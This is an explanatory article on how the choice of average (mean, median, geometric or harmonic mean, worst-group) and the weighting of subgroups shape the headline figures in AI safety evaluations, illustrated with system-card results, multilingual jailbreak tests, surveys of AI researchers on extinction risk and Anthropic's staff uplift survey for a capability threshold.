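# Mean, median and subgroup mix in the aggregate figures of AI safety reports

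## What goes into a headline score

Developers and government institutes test AI models for safety by running them on large sets of prompts and tasks. Some prompts ask for help with a crime, some try to trick the model into ignoring its rules (a jailbreak), and others are harmless questions the model should answer. A single evaluation can produce thousands of graded responses. Few people will read them, so the published report gives a few figures instead, such as the percentage of harmful requests the model went along with, the percentage of attacks that worked, or how much faster people finished a job with the model than without it. A headline score is the single figure a report gives for a whole evaluation.

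Many headline scores first appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 opens with a summary of the model and the evaluations the company ran before release. Such summaries can compress results heavily. The one for Claude Opus 5 covers usage policy, user wellbeing, child safety, bias and integrity in a few sentences, which describe the rate of harmless responses as high and the rate of needless refusals as among the lowest of any recent model.

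The same graded responses can yield several headline scores, all correctly calculated. The reported score depends on what kind of average the evaluator uses and how much weight they give each prompt, language or type of harm.

### From one attempt to one figure

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides an evaluation into selecting the items, scoring the model on each item, and aggregating the scores. An item is a prompt or task, and an attempt is one run of the model on it. A person or another language model grades each attempt, usually as a pass or a fail. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) relied on proportions of binary outcomes as their main or only measure. Pass-or-fail grading loses information before any scores are averaged, because a vague hint and a full set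 of instructions for the same crime both count as one failure.

The grades can also be wrong. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, run by institutes from eight countries and the European Union. It compares a language model's grades with those of human annotators. The two sets of grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The institutes used the human grade in these cases, so their figures would have been different if they had used only the automated grader.

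The first averaging step turns attempts into an item rate. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators often run every item more than once. Suppose an unsafe answer counts as 1 and a safe one as 0, and a model gives one unsafe answer in five attempts at a prompt. The mean of the five results is 0.2, the most common result is 0 and the maximum is 1. All three are reasonable summaries, but they lead to very different totals over a thousand items.

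Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers all three. It takes the mean unless the evaluator asks for something else, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, a page of the software's documentation. It then averages over items, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. The ten-language exercise had little to average at this level because the institutes took their results from a single run per language, after running the English prompts three times and the Japanese prompts twice to check consistency.

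Items can be grouped by a shared feature, such as language or harm type, and a group's score is normally the mean of its items' scores. Inspect can calculate a score for every group and an "all" figure for the whole test. By default, the "all" figure is calculated over the items, so larger groups count for more. One setting changes it to the mean of the group scores. An evaluator who never looks at that setting may be weighting groups by size without having decided to.

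Inspect shows the first metric of the first score as the headline unless the evaluator names another. UK AISI warns that this default shows the wrong number when a scorer lists its standard error (a measure of uncertainty) before its accuracy.

Some evaluations add more levels of averaging. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which compares training datasets in several languages, first averages the tasks within each category and then averages the categories with equal weight, so that a category doesn't count for more because it has more tasks. This gives individual tasks in smaller categories more weight. If there are two categories, one with ten tasks and one with two, each task in the first carries 5% of the total and each task in the second carries 25%.

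### Averages and weights

The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number. The median is the value with half the results below it and half above. If a model's failure rates on ten prompts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 40%, the mean is 6% and the median is 2%. The prompt with the 40% rate accounts for two thirds of the mean, but the median would stay at 2% even if the model failed on that prompt every time.

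These ten values form a skewed distribution, meaning they stretch much further in one direction than in the other. Safety results often have this shape because most prompts cause no trouble and a few cause a lot. Percentiles describe such a distribution in more detail than a single average. A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of results fall, so 90% of results fall below the 90th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile.

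Weights enter as soon as an average runs over groups. If the groups have failure rates r₁, r₂ and so on, a weighted average of them is

headline score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

where the weights w add up to 1. The mix is the share of each group, task type, model or setting in what the evaluator averages, and it supplies these weights. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the same formula to build a population's answers to a survey question out of the answers of its subgroups. They attach a condition to it: the groups must not overlap, and together they must cover everyone. A French prompt about weapons belongs to a language group and to a harm group, and an average that ran over both kinds of group at once would count it twice.

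A good aggregate score also does not show that the subgroup scores are good. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second is wrong by 60 percentage points on each, but its prediction for the whole population, 50%, is exactly right.

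Two ways of weighting an average are common. A pooled average, which many papers call a micro-average, counts every item equally, so large groups affect it most. An equal-group average, or macro-average, counts every group equally, whatever its size. *Gate AI* (2026), a language-model security evaluation that draws on many source datasets, reports both and treats a large gap between them as a sign that some sources behave differently from the rest. Its equal-group average includes only the sources on which the metric is defined.

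An evaluator can also give all the weight to one group. The worst-group score, for example, is the model's score on the group where it does worst. If the test's mix of groups doesn't suit the question, the evaluator can reweight the average using a stated mix, such as the mix in real use.

### One test with five results

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 harmful prompts in three languages, once each, and counts a failure whenever the model complies. Most of the prompts are in language A. The last column shows each language's share of the model's future users.

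| Language | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 8 | 1% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 150 | 3 | 2% | 15% | 25% |
| C | 50 | 10 | 20% | 5% | 15% |

The pooled rate is 21 failures in 1,000 prompts, or 2.1%. It measures how often the model failed on this set of prompts. It would also be the failure rate in use if harmful requests arrived in the proportions 80/15/5, but those proportions may reflect only which prompts were easy to write or translate.

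The equal-group average is (1 + 2 + 20) / 3, or 7.7%. This is the expected failure rate in a language picked at random from the three. It suits a developer who wants the safeguards to hold equally well in every supported language, but it does not directly measure how many harmful answers users will receive.

The median failure rate is 2%, which is the model's rate in the middle language. It would still be 2% if the model failed on nine in ten prompts in language C. That stability makes the median useful for describing the ordinary case, but it is a serious weakness in a safety figure.

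For someone who writes in language C, the relevant figure is the worst-group score, 20%, which measures how the safeguards perform for the users they serve least well.

Reweighting to the 60/25/15 mix gives 0.60 × 1% + 0.25 × 2% + 0.15 × 20%, or 4.1%. This is the best of the five estimates of how often harmful requests would succeed in practice, provided that harmful requests have the same language mix as general use and that the test's failure rates also hold in real use. Language C accounts for 3.0 of the 4.1 points, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of C's share. Each percentage point of use that moves from A to C adds 0.19 points. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment for real-world prevalence, and in their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores differ by an order of magnitude in implied risk.

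The five figures run from 2% to 20% because the model's failure rate differs between languages. If it were 2% in all three, all five figures would be 2% and the choice of weights would not matter. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports the same pattern across 19 benchmarks and five model families. Pruning the overrepresented subdomains changed the aggregate score substantially where performance was uneven, but comparatively little where it was uniform. Comparing the group scores is therefore the quickest way to find out whether the weights matter.

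It is also unclear what any of these percentages measures. *New Report*, a summary that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a test's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report the mean of all question scores without saying which of the two they are measuring.

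The difference between counting failures on a test set and estimating the failure rate for similar prompts matters most in small groups. The model failed on ten of the 50 prompts in language C, which is compatible with a failure rate of about 11% to 33% on all similar prompts in that language (a 95% Wilson interval, the method that UK AISI recommends for pass/fail scores). Weighting groups equally makes a small group's problems more visible, but it also adds more of that group's sampling noise to the average. If the other two rates stay fixed, the range for language C moves the equal-group average between 4.7% and 12%, and the pooled rate only between 1.7% and 2.8%.

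### The same choices in published figures

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports an overall harmless response rate of 97.84% on requests that violate the company's policies. The rate is 98.33% without extended reasoning and 97.35% with it. The overall figure equals the simple average of these two rates, and also of the rates in the seven test languages, which all lie between 97.53% and 98.06%. The rate varies by less than one percentage point within each breakdown, but neither shows whether it varies more across other subgroups.

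Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points lower overall than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic attributes the drop almost entirely to conversations about illegal and controlled substances. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately in more than 25% of these conversations, compared with less than 5% for Opus 4.6. If a rise of over 20 points in one category's failure rate moved the total by 1.4 points, that category can have carried only about 7% of the weight. Anthropic had just added the category to the test. Without it, the two models would have had nearly identical headline scores, and if it had carried several times the weight, the gap would have been several times wider.

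The headline scores from the ten-language exercise do not by themselves show how the harm types were weighted. Vij and colleagues report a mean acceptability rate, the share of responses that were safe and relevant, of 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other. The full English set holds 251 jailbreak prompts, 148 on privacy and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Jailbreaks would therefore make up 36% of a pooled average but 20% of an equally weighted average over the five harm types. They were also the weakest area, with acceptability near 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one of the models. If a model scored 50% on jailbreaks and 95% on everything else, its pooled average would be 79% and its equally weighted average 86%.

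The prompts also varied by language. The Cantonese test covered only privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, with no jailbreaks, so a Cantonese score averages over an easier set than a Japanese one. Vij and colleagues note that the top-line figures may exclude languages with partial translations. Excluding a language gives it a weight of zero, which may well be fairer than comparing it on different prompts, but readers need to know that it was excluded.

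### The order of the decisions

Anyone producing a headline score has to choose the average first, since the same results can cross a safety threshold on the mean and stay below it on the median. The evaluator then sets the weights, because changing the mix of subgroups can reverse a comparison between models. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. Next, the evaluator examines the tail, meaning the rare and severe failures that averages tend to hide, and decides what to report beside the headline. Checking someone else's published score comes last, because it means working out which of these choices the publisher made.

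## Choosing between the mean, the median and other averages

The ten failure rates in the opening section (0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 40%) have a mean of 6% and a median of 2%. A developer could truthfully report either as the average failure rate, so a reader who sees only one needs some idea of how much the other might differ.

### How far apart the mean and the median can be

The mean and the median are never more than one standard deviation apart. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the ten failure rates it is 11.5 percentage points, and the 4-point gap between the mean and the median is about a third of that.

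The proof is short. Write M for the mean, m for the median, s for the standard deviation and x for a single result:

|M − m| = |average of (x − m)| ≤ average of |x − m| ≤ average of |x − M| ≤ s

Positive and negative distances can partly cancel in an average, so removing the signs cannot make the average smaller. The median is the point with the smallest average distance to the results, so the average distance to the mean is at least as large. Squaring gives long distances extra weight, so the standard deviation is at least as large as the average distance to the mean.

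Pass-or-fail grades can come very close to this limit. Suppose a model fails on 49 of 100 prompts and each failure counts as 1. The mean is 49%, the median is 0% and the standard deviation is 50 points. If it fails on two more of the prompts, the mean rises to 51% and the median to 100%. The median of raw pass-or-fail grades therefore shows only which outcome was more common. A median makes more sense for values that vary more finely, such as failure rates per prompt or per language.

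The limit also applies only to the difference between the two averages, not to their ratio. If a model fails on one prompt in 100, the mean failure rate is 1%, the median is 0 and the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. The gap is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the median doesn't reflect any of the failures.

We can't estimate the ratio of the mean to the median without assuming a shape for the distribution. A common choice for times, costs and speed-ups is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. It tends to arise when many separate factors multiply together. If the natural logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the median is exp(μ) and the mean is exp(μ + σ²/2), so the mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median. σ is easiest to interpret as a factor of exp(σ), since about two thirds of the values lie between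 the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it.

| σ | Two thirds of values lie within | Mean ÷ median | Share of values below the mean | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a factor of 1.6 | 1.13 | 60% | 0.22 |
| 1 | a factor of 2.7 | 1.65 | 69% | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | a factor of 4.5 | 3.1 | 77% | 0.23 |
| 2 | a factor of 7.4 | 7.4 | 84% | 0.12 |

At σ = 1.5, more than three quarters of the cases fall below the mean. The last column shows the gap between the mean and the median in standard deviations, which is widest at about σ = 1. It then shrinks as the skew increases, because a few enormous values raise the standard deviation faster than they widen the gap. In the table, a gap of only 0.12 standard deviations corresponds to a mean more than seven times the median.

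The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product of n values, or equivalently the exponential of their average logarithm. For log-normal data it therefore estimates the median, with less sampling noise than the sample median because it uses the size of every value rather than only their order. For other distributions, the geometric mean and the median can differ.

Many textbooks give the rule of thumb that the mean is above the median when a distribution has a long tail of high values, and below it when the long tail is of low values. The ten failure rates fit this rule, but many datasets do not. Paul von Hippel showed in *Mean, Median, and Skew* (2005) that the rule fails most often with discrete data, where many results share the same few values, and that it can also fail when a distribution has several peaks.

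Safety tests produce both kinds of data. Suppose an evaluator runs ten prompts five times each and counts 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 unsafe answers. The counts have a tail of high values (the standard skewness coefficient is +1.3), but the mean is 0.8 and the median is 1. Now suppose a model's failure rates in nine languages are 1, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 16%. The mean is 5% and the median is 6%, even though the model does far worse in one language than in the rest. If the rate in that language rose to 25%, the mean and median would both be 6%. A small gap between the two, or a mean below the median, therefore doesn't rule out a bad tail, and a reader has to look at the individual values to check for one.

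### What the mean and the median are good for

The mean is the right average for estimating a total. If each of the ten prompts arrives 1,000 times, the model gives 600 unsafe answers, which is 6% of 10,000. Multiplying the median by 10,000 would give only 200. The mean is also the right average for expected harm. If nine incidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million, the median is $1,000, but anyone who has to pay for all ten should budget for the mean of $100,900 per incident.

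A reader who knows the mean and size of every group can also calculate the overall mean, or reweight it to a different mix of groups. From group medians, the reader can tell only that the overall median lies between the lowest and the highest of them.

A median failure rate of 2% means that the model fails at most 2% of the time on at least half the prompts. The median is also stable, so one badly misgraded prompt barely changes it. Percentiles and worst-case measures, covered later, work better for rare harms.

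The choice of average can change which model ranks first. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 31 prompts in Saudi dialect. Human scorers gave points for each correct element of an answer and subtracted points for errors the model introduced, so scores could be negative. The test measures cultural knowledge, not safety, but its scoring resembles that of a safety test in which a harmful answer scores lower than no answer.

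| Model | Mean score per prompt | Median | Points earned ÷ points available | Standard deviation | Prompts below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 58.3% | 52.9% | 22.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 61.5% | 54.3% | 33.7 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 54.2% | 51.5% | 16.6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 55.2% | 43.0% | 29.2 | 4 |

The leaderboard ranks models by mean score, which puts Kimi K3 first. GPT-5.6 leads on the median and on the share of points earned. At the other end of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 is 8 points behind Gemini 3.7 on the mean but 1 point ahead on the median. Its typical answer was about as good as Gemini's, and the 8-point gap comes from its worst answers, including four that the scorers judged to do more harm than good. Those four matter to someone choosing a model for customers who can't spot a wrong answer, but the median doesn't reflect how bad they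 were.

These comparisons don't show whether Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 is better. With 31 prompts, the standard error of the mean (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts) is about 4 points for Kimi K3 and 6 for GPT-5.6, so a half-point lead could easily be due to chance.

### Three tasks and their speed-ups

Averaging ratios takes more care than averaging percentages. Suppose a developer times three tasks that each take ten hours without an AI system. With the system, the tasks take ten hours, five hours and one hour, which gives speed-ups of 1, 2 and 10.

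| Average | Calculation | Result | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1 + 2 + 10) / 3 | 4.3 | People who spend equal time on each kind of task get 4.3 times as much done, measured in hours of unaided work |
| Median | middle value | 2 | The middle task went twice as fast |
| Geometric mean | ∛(1 × 2 × 10) | 2.7 | Three speed-ups of 2.7 would multiply to the same product |
| Harmonic mean | 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/10) | 1.9 | Doing all three tasks takes 1/1.9 of the time it used to |

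The true overall speed-up is 1.9, because 30 hours of work now take 16. The harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, gives this figure. The reciprocal of a speed-up is the share of the old time that a task still takes. For positive values that aren't all equal, the harmonic mean is the lowest of the three means, the geometric mean is in the middle and the ordinary mean is the highest.

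A reader who took the mean of 4.3 as the overall speed-up would expect the three tasks to take about 7 hours, which is 9 hours too low. The error grows with the largest speed-up. If the third task sped up 100 times instead of 10, the mean would be 34 and the geometric mean 5.8, but the overall speed-up would only rise from 1.88 to 1.99. It could never pass 2, because the other two tasks would still take 15 hours.

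The mean is a valid figure, but it is useful only in an unusual situation. Someone who now spends one hour on each of three kinds of task gets through work that would have taken one, two and ten hours before, so they do 13 hours' worth of work in three. This only helps if there is ten times as much of the third kind of work worth doing. A developer who has just automated the writing of test scripts may well find that nobody needs ten times as many.

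The problem is clearest when some tasks slow down. If one ten-hour task takes half as long and another takes twice as long, the speed-ups are 2 and 0.5, and the total time rises from 20 hours to 25. The arithmetic mean of the speed-ups is 1.25, which suggests a 25% gain, and the geometric mean is 1, which suggests no change. Only the harmonic mean, 0.8, correctly shows a loss.

A plain harmonic mean works here because the tasks were equally long without the system. When the lengths differ, each speed-up has to be weighted by the task's unaided hours. Suppose the tasks took 2, 8 and 20 hours without the system, and the speed-ups are again 1, 2 and 10. The tasks now take 2, 4 and 2 hours, so the total falls from 30 hours to 8, and the overall speed-up is 3.75. This is double the earlier figure because the system gives the longest task the largest speed-up.

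The simplest remedy is to add up the hours with and without the system and divide one total by the other. This isn't possible if a survey asks staff only for a speed-up factor.

### The dispute over benchmark averages

Computer engineers argued over these averages in the 1980s. They rated machines by timing a set of programs and dividing each time by a reference machine's time for the same program, which put the programs on a common scale. In *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, Philip Fleming and John Wallace (1986) objected to taking the ordinary mean of these ratios.

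| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2 minutes | 80 minutes | 82 minutes |
| System B | 8 minutes | 20 minutes | 28 minutes |

With A as the reference, B's times are 4 and 0.25. Their mean is 2.1, so B looks about half as fast as A. If B is the reference instead, A's times are 0.25 and 4, and A looks about half as fast as B. The geometric mean is 1 whichever machine is the reference. Fleming and Wallace proved that it is the only average that meets a few reasonable requirements. The decisive requirement is that the average of a product equals the product of the averages, which makes the choice of reference machine irrelevant.

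James Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that consistency is not enough. B takes 28 minutes to do the work that A does in 82, yet their geometric means are equal. Smith wanted the single number to follow the total time the work takes. That means using the ordinary mean for times and the harmonic mean for rates, and dividing by a reference machine's results, if at all, only after averaging.

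Smith's argument is stronger when there is a real workload to add up, such as hours, costs or computing power. His rule also solves the reference problem, because the ratio of two totals gives the same comparison whichever machine is the reference. But the rule needs a workload. The total of 82 minutes assumes that users run each task once. If they run the first task 100 times as often as the second, A is much faster (280 minutes against 820).

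The geometric mean is useful when the figures have no meaningful total. Suppose a developer measures how far a new safeguard reduces the success rates of many attacks, and nobody knows how often each attack occurs. The geometric mean of the before-and-after ratios is a fair summary of the relative change. It doesn't measure how many attacks will succeed, because a cut from 2% to 1% counts the same as one from 80% to 40%.

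A single zero makes the geometric mean zero. If a safeguard halves the success rates of two attacks and stops a third completely, the ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their geometric mean is 0, the same as if the safeguard had stopped all three. Evaluators can replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on the number they choose. Using 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.14, while 0.001 gives 0.06, so they should report their choice. The geometric mean can't be used with negative scores, like those in the Saudi dialect test.

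*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues (2021), later questioned the use of the median in research on programs that learn to play Atari games. Papers in that field usually reported the median score over games because a few games with huge scores would dominate the mean. Training is expensive, so they often calculated the median from only a handful of runs per game. On a benchmark of 26 games, the median is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th best game scores. The other 24 scores matter only for which side of the middle they fall on, so a program could score zero on nearly half the games without changing the median. Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms up to 100 times per game and found that medians from a few runs varied enough that they could change which algorithm seemed better.

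They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the middle half. They apply it to all runs of all games together. With five runs on each of 26 games, it averages about 65 scores, whereas the median depends on only the two middle games. For data that follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more results than the mean to reach the same precision, and the interquartile mean needs about 20% more. With heavy tails, the order can reverse, making the mean the least precise of the three.

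This makes the interquartile mean a good average for ranking models by capability but a poor one for harm. For the ten failure rates it is 2.1%, almost the same as the median, and it excludes the prompt on which the model fails 40% of the time. An extremely high failure rate on one type of request may be the most useful finding in the evaluation, unlike an extremely high score in one Atari game, which is a distraction.

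Another practical advantage of the mean is that its standard error has a simple formula, as Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) point out in *From tests to effect sizes*. For the median or the geometric mean, one generally has to estimate the standard error by resampling, which means drawing many random samples from the data and seeing how much the average changes. This takes their software seconds or minutes once the model runs are finished, so it is hardly a reason to avoid those averages, but it may help explain why reports that use them sometimes leave out the error bars.

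Sälevä and colleagues also measured the sources of noise by having four models answer the same questions in several languages. A model's scores differed between languages by a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, while repeating the test in one language moved the score by about 1 point on average. An error bar based only on repeated runs therefore reflects how precisely the evaluator has measured these particular languages. It is far too narrow for a claim about languages in general, whichever average is reported.

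Scores from different tasks may need to be put on a common scale before they are averaged. A model that guesses gets 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options, so a raw average mixes points for knowledge with points for luck. One fix is to subtract the chance level from the score, then divide by the gap between the chance level and a perfect score. A score of 60% on yes-or-no questions then becomes (60 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 20%, and so does a score of 40% on four-option questions. Another fix is to express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average of the models being compared. This puts the tasks on a common scale, but a model's score then depends on which other models are in the comparison and can't be interpreted by itself.

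Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, show how much such choices can matter in combination. They scored six small Norwegian language models with two evaluation setups, each of which looks defensible. One subtracted the chance level and averaged over task categories, while the other used standard deviations and averaged over individual tasks. The rankings were largely reversed, with a Kendall correlation of −0.6, which for six models without ties means that 12 of the 15 pairs were in the opposite order. The setups also differed in how they posed the questions and graded the answers, so the reversal can't be attributed to averaging alone. Still, a developer who used one setup to choose training data would have picked the dataset that the other ranked last.

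### What AI researchers expect

The gap between mean and median has received the most public attention in surveys about human extinction. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, which took place in December 2024 but whose results were not published until September 2026.

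The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was about three times that. In the latest edition the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. A Czech report, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same figures in round numbers. The ratio of mean to median has fallen from about 3 to 1.8.

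A median of 10% means that at least half of the respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and at least half put it at 10% or less. It does not follow that researchers as a group believe the chance is 10%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the same survey: a quarter of the answers were at or below 1%, and a quarter were at or above 25%. He takes this as a sign that the field can't agree on anything, which is hard to dispute when the quartiles differ by a factor of 25.

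The mean of 18% gives every respondent's estimate the same weight, so it is the figure to use in a calculation of expected harm if one trusts the respondents equally. However, it depends heavily on the most worried respondents. With quartiles of 1, 10 and 25%, the lower three quarters of the respondents can contribute at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 25 = 9 points to the mean. The top quarter must supply the rest, so at least half of the mean comes from people whose average estimate is at least 36%.

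These answers also show the limits of the log-normal formula. A log-normal distribution with a median of 10% and an upper quartile of 25% has σ = 1.36 and a mean of about 25%. The actual mean is much lower, partly because a probability can't go above 100%. A single answer of 0% also makes the geometric mean 0.

The two averages also changed by different amounts between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. The median doubled, while the mean rose from roughly 15% to 18%. Because respondents like round numbers, a median of this kind tends to stay at 5% until enough people move, then jump to 10%. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% across three pooled wordings of the question. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%, and the mean would have fallen by a tenth of a point.

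The 2023 answers were close to that tipping point. IFLScience, a science news site, quotes the survey team as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance above 10%, depending on the wording. (This presumably includes those who said exactly 10%, since no wording had a median above it.) One of the four wordings listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods already had a median of 10% in 2023. So anyone who compared the wordings in 2023 could have seen part of what now looks like a doubling in a year.

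Journalists have sometimes confused the averages. IFLScience called the 2023 survey's median of 5% the "mean" prediction, though the true mean was three times as high. Gizmodo wrote that a survey of leading AI scientists "says there's a 5% chance" of AI wiping out humanity, as if the scientists had agreed on a number. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, though hostile to the survey, described the median correctly and just as briefly by saying that half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

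Choosing a different average doesn't fix problems with the survey's sample or its question. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. The question also covers more than extinction, so 18% is not the respondents' estimate of the chance that everyone dies. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* raises the more basic objection that such probabilities, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, aren't based on a validated model or method. If that is right, the survey is evidence of what researchers believe, and neither the mean nor the median should be treated as a measured probability in a cost-benefit calculation.

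The same surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and dates are harder to average than percentages. If three researchers answer 2030, 2040 and never, the median is 2040 and the mean doesn't exist. AI Impacts instead asks each respondent for probabilities and years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement. Suppose one researcher is certain that such machines will exist by 2040 and two others put the chance at 40%. The mean probability is 60% and the median is 40%, so the choice of average determines whether the combined forecast shows the machines as more likely than not to exist by 2040.

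Portfolio gives the latest 50% date as 2042, down from 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the latest survey asked about the automation of all occupations, the 50% date was 2098. The survey team is unsure why the two dates are 56 years apart.

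## When a safety threshold depends on which average is used

The choice of average matters most when a developer compares the result with a fixed limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for models that could cause catastrophic harm, contains several such limits. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, one of them, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model reached this limit, Anthropic had to meet a demanding security standard and make a case that the model wouldn't do unacceptable harm by pursuing goals of its own.

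Anthropic checks for this ability with what it calls rule-out tests. A low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability, while a high score only means the company has to look more closely. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the limits on the automated tests, so Anthropic also relied on a survey of its staff.

### Eighteen estimates for Claude Opus 4.5

Eighteen members of technical staff took part. Anthropic recruited them mainly from its 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its programming tool. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and then estimated their uplift, meaning how much more productive the model made them.

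Anthropic set two conditions for ruling the ability out. Fewer than half of the survey participants had to believe that the model could completely automate an entry-level researcher, and their median estimate of the productivity boost had to be below 3×. No participant believed the model could do this, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or 2×, so the survey met both conditions.

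The mean estimate was a 220% gain. A gain of 100% means twice as much work, or 2×, so a gain of 220% is 3.2×. If Anthropic had used the mean instead of the median in its condition, the same 18 answers would have failed it. The limit is a multiplier and the results are percentage gains, so a reader could easily mistake 220% for 2.2× and think that the mean passes too.

Anthropic also reports that nine of the 18 participants gave an answer of at least 100%. Since the mean was 220%, the 18 answers add up to 3,960 percentage points. The nine answers below 100% account for less than 900 of those points. That leaves more than 3,060 for the top nine, an average of more than 340%, or 4.4×. If the lower half averaged 50%, the upper half averaged 390%.

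The same figures set an upper limit on the harmonic and geometric means, which Anthropic did not publish. Both are highest when the answers are as even as the figures allow, with nine people just under 2× and nine at 4.4×.

| Average of the 18 multipliers | Value | Below 3×? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2× | Yes |
| Harmonic mean | under 2.8× | Yes |
| Geometric mean | under 3× (at most 2.97×) | Yes |
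| Mean | 3.2× | No |

The mean was only 20 points above the 200% gain that corresponds to 3×, so one participant could have brought it down to that limit by answering 360 points lower. The median has the opposite problem, because it would have stayed the same even if the eight highest answers had all been 10,000%.

Failing the condition would have meant only that the survey couldn't rule out that Opus 4.5 could replace a researcher. Anthropic also based its conclusion on its expectation that the model would lose coherence over several weeks of work and collaborate worse than a junior colleague. The practical consequences would probably have been small, because the model already had the required security and Anthropic believed it could make the case about the model's goals. Still, the survey was one of the few pieces of evidence that could clearly indicate the model was below the threshold,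 and whether it did depended on which average was used.

### Best, mean and median in one set of tasks

Anthropic's automated research tasks address the same limit, but the deciding statistic differs from task to task.

| Task | Limit | Result for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100× faster | Best attempt 252×; mean also above the limit |
| Forecast a time series | Error below 5.8 (easy) or 5.3 (hard) | Lowest error 5.66 (easy) and 5.71 (hard) |
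| Improve a weaker model's score on a text-based task | 0.9 | Best attempt 0.975; mean below the limit |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× faster | Average 16.5× |
| Train a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 | Best attempts 19.5 and 19.2 in two versions; medians also above the limit |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of tests | 93.7% of basic tests, 69.4% of complex tests |

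In the text-based task, Opus 4.5 has to write a program that guides Claude Haiku 3, an older and weaker model, through a reinforcement learning problem. Anthropic estimates that a score of 0.9 takes a person about eight hours. The best attempt passed 0.9, and Anthropic counted the result as crossing the threshold even though the mean score did not.

The best score suits a rule-out test, because a single success is enough to show that the model can do the task. A company that used the mean might conclude that a model lacks an ability that it has but uses unreliably. But the best score can also hide progress. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the same best score as for Opus 4.5, 0.975, while the mean is well above 0.9 for the first time. Opus 4.6 could do regularly what Opus 4.5 had done only some of the time.

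Whether a newer model's best score beats an older model's can also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and prompts. On the low-level code task, the best speed-up was 252× for Opus 4.5 and 190× for Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's standard scaffold, but Opus 4.6 reached 427× with an experimental scaffold.

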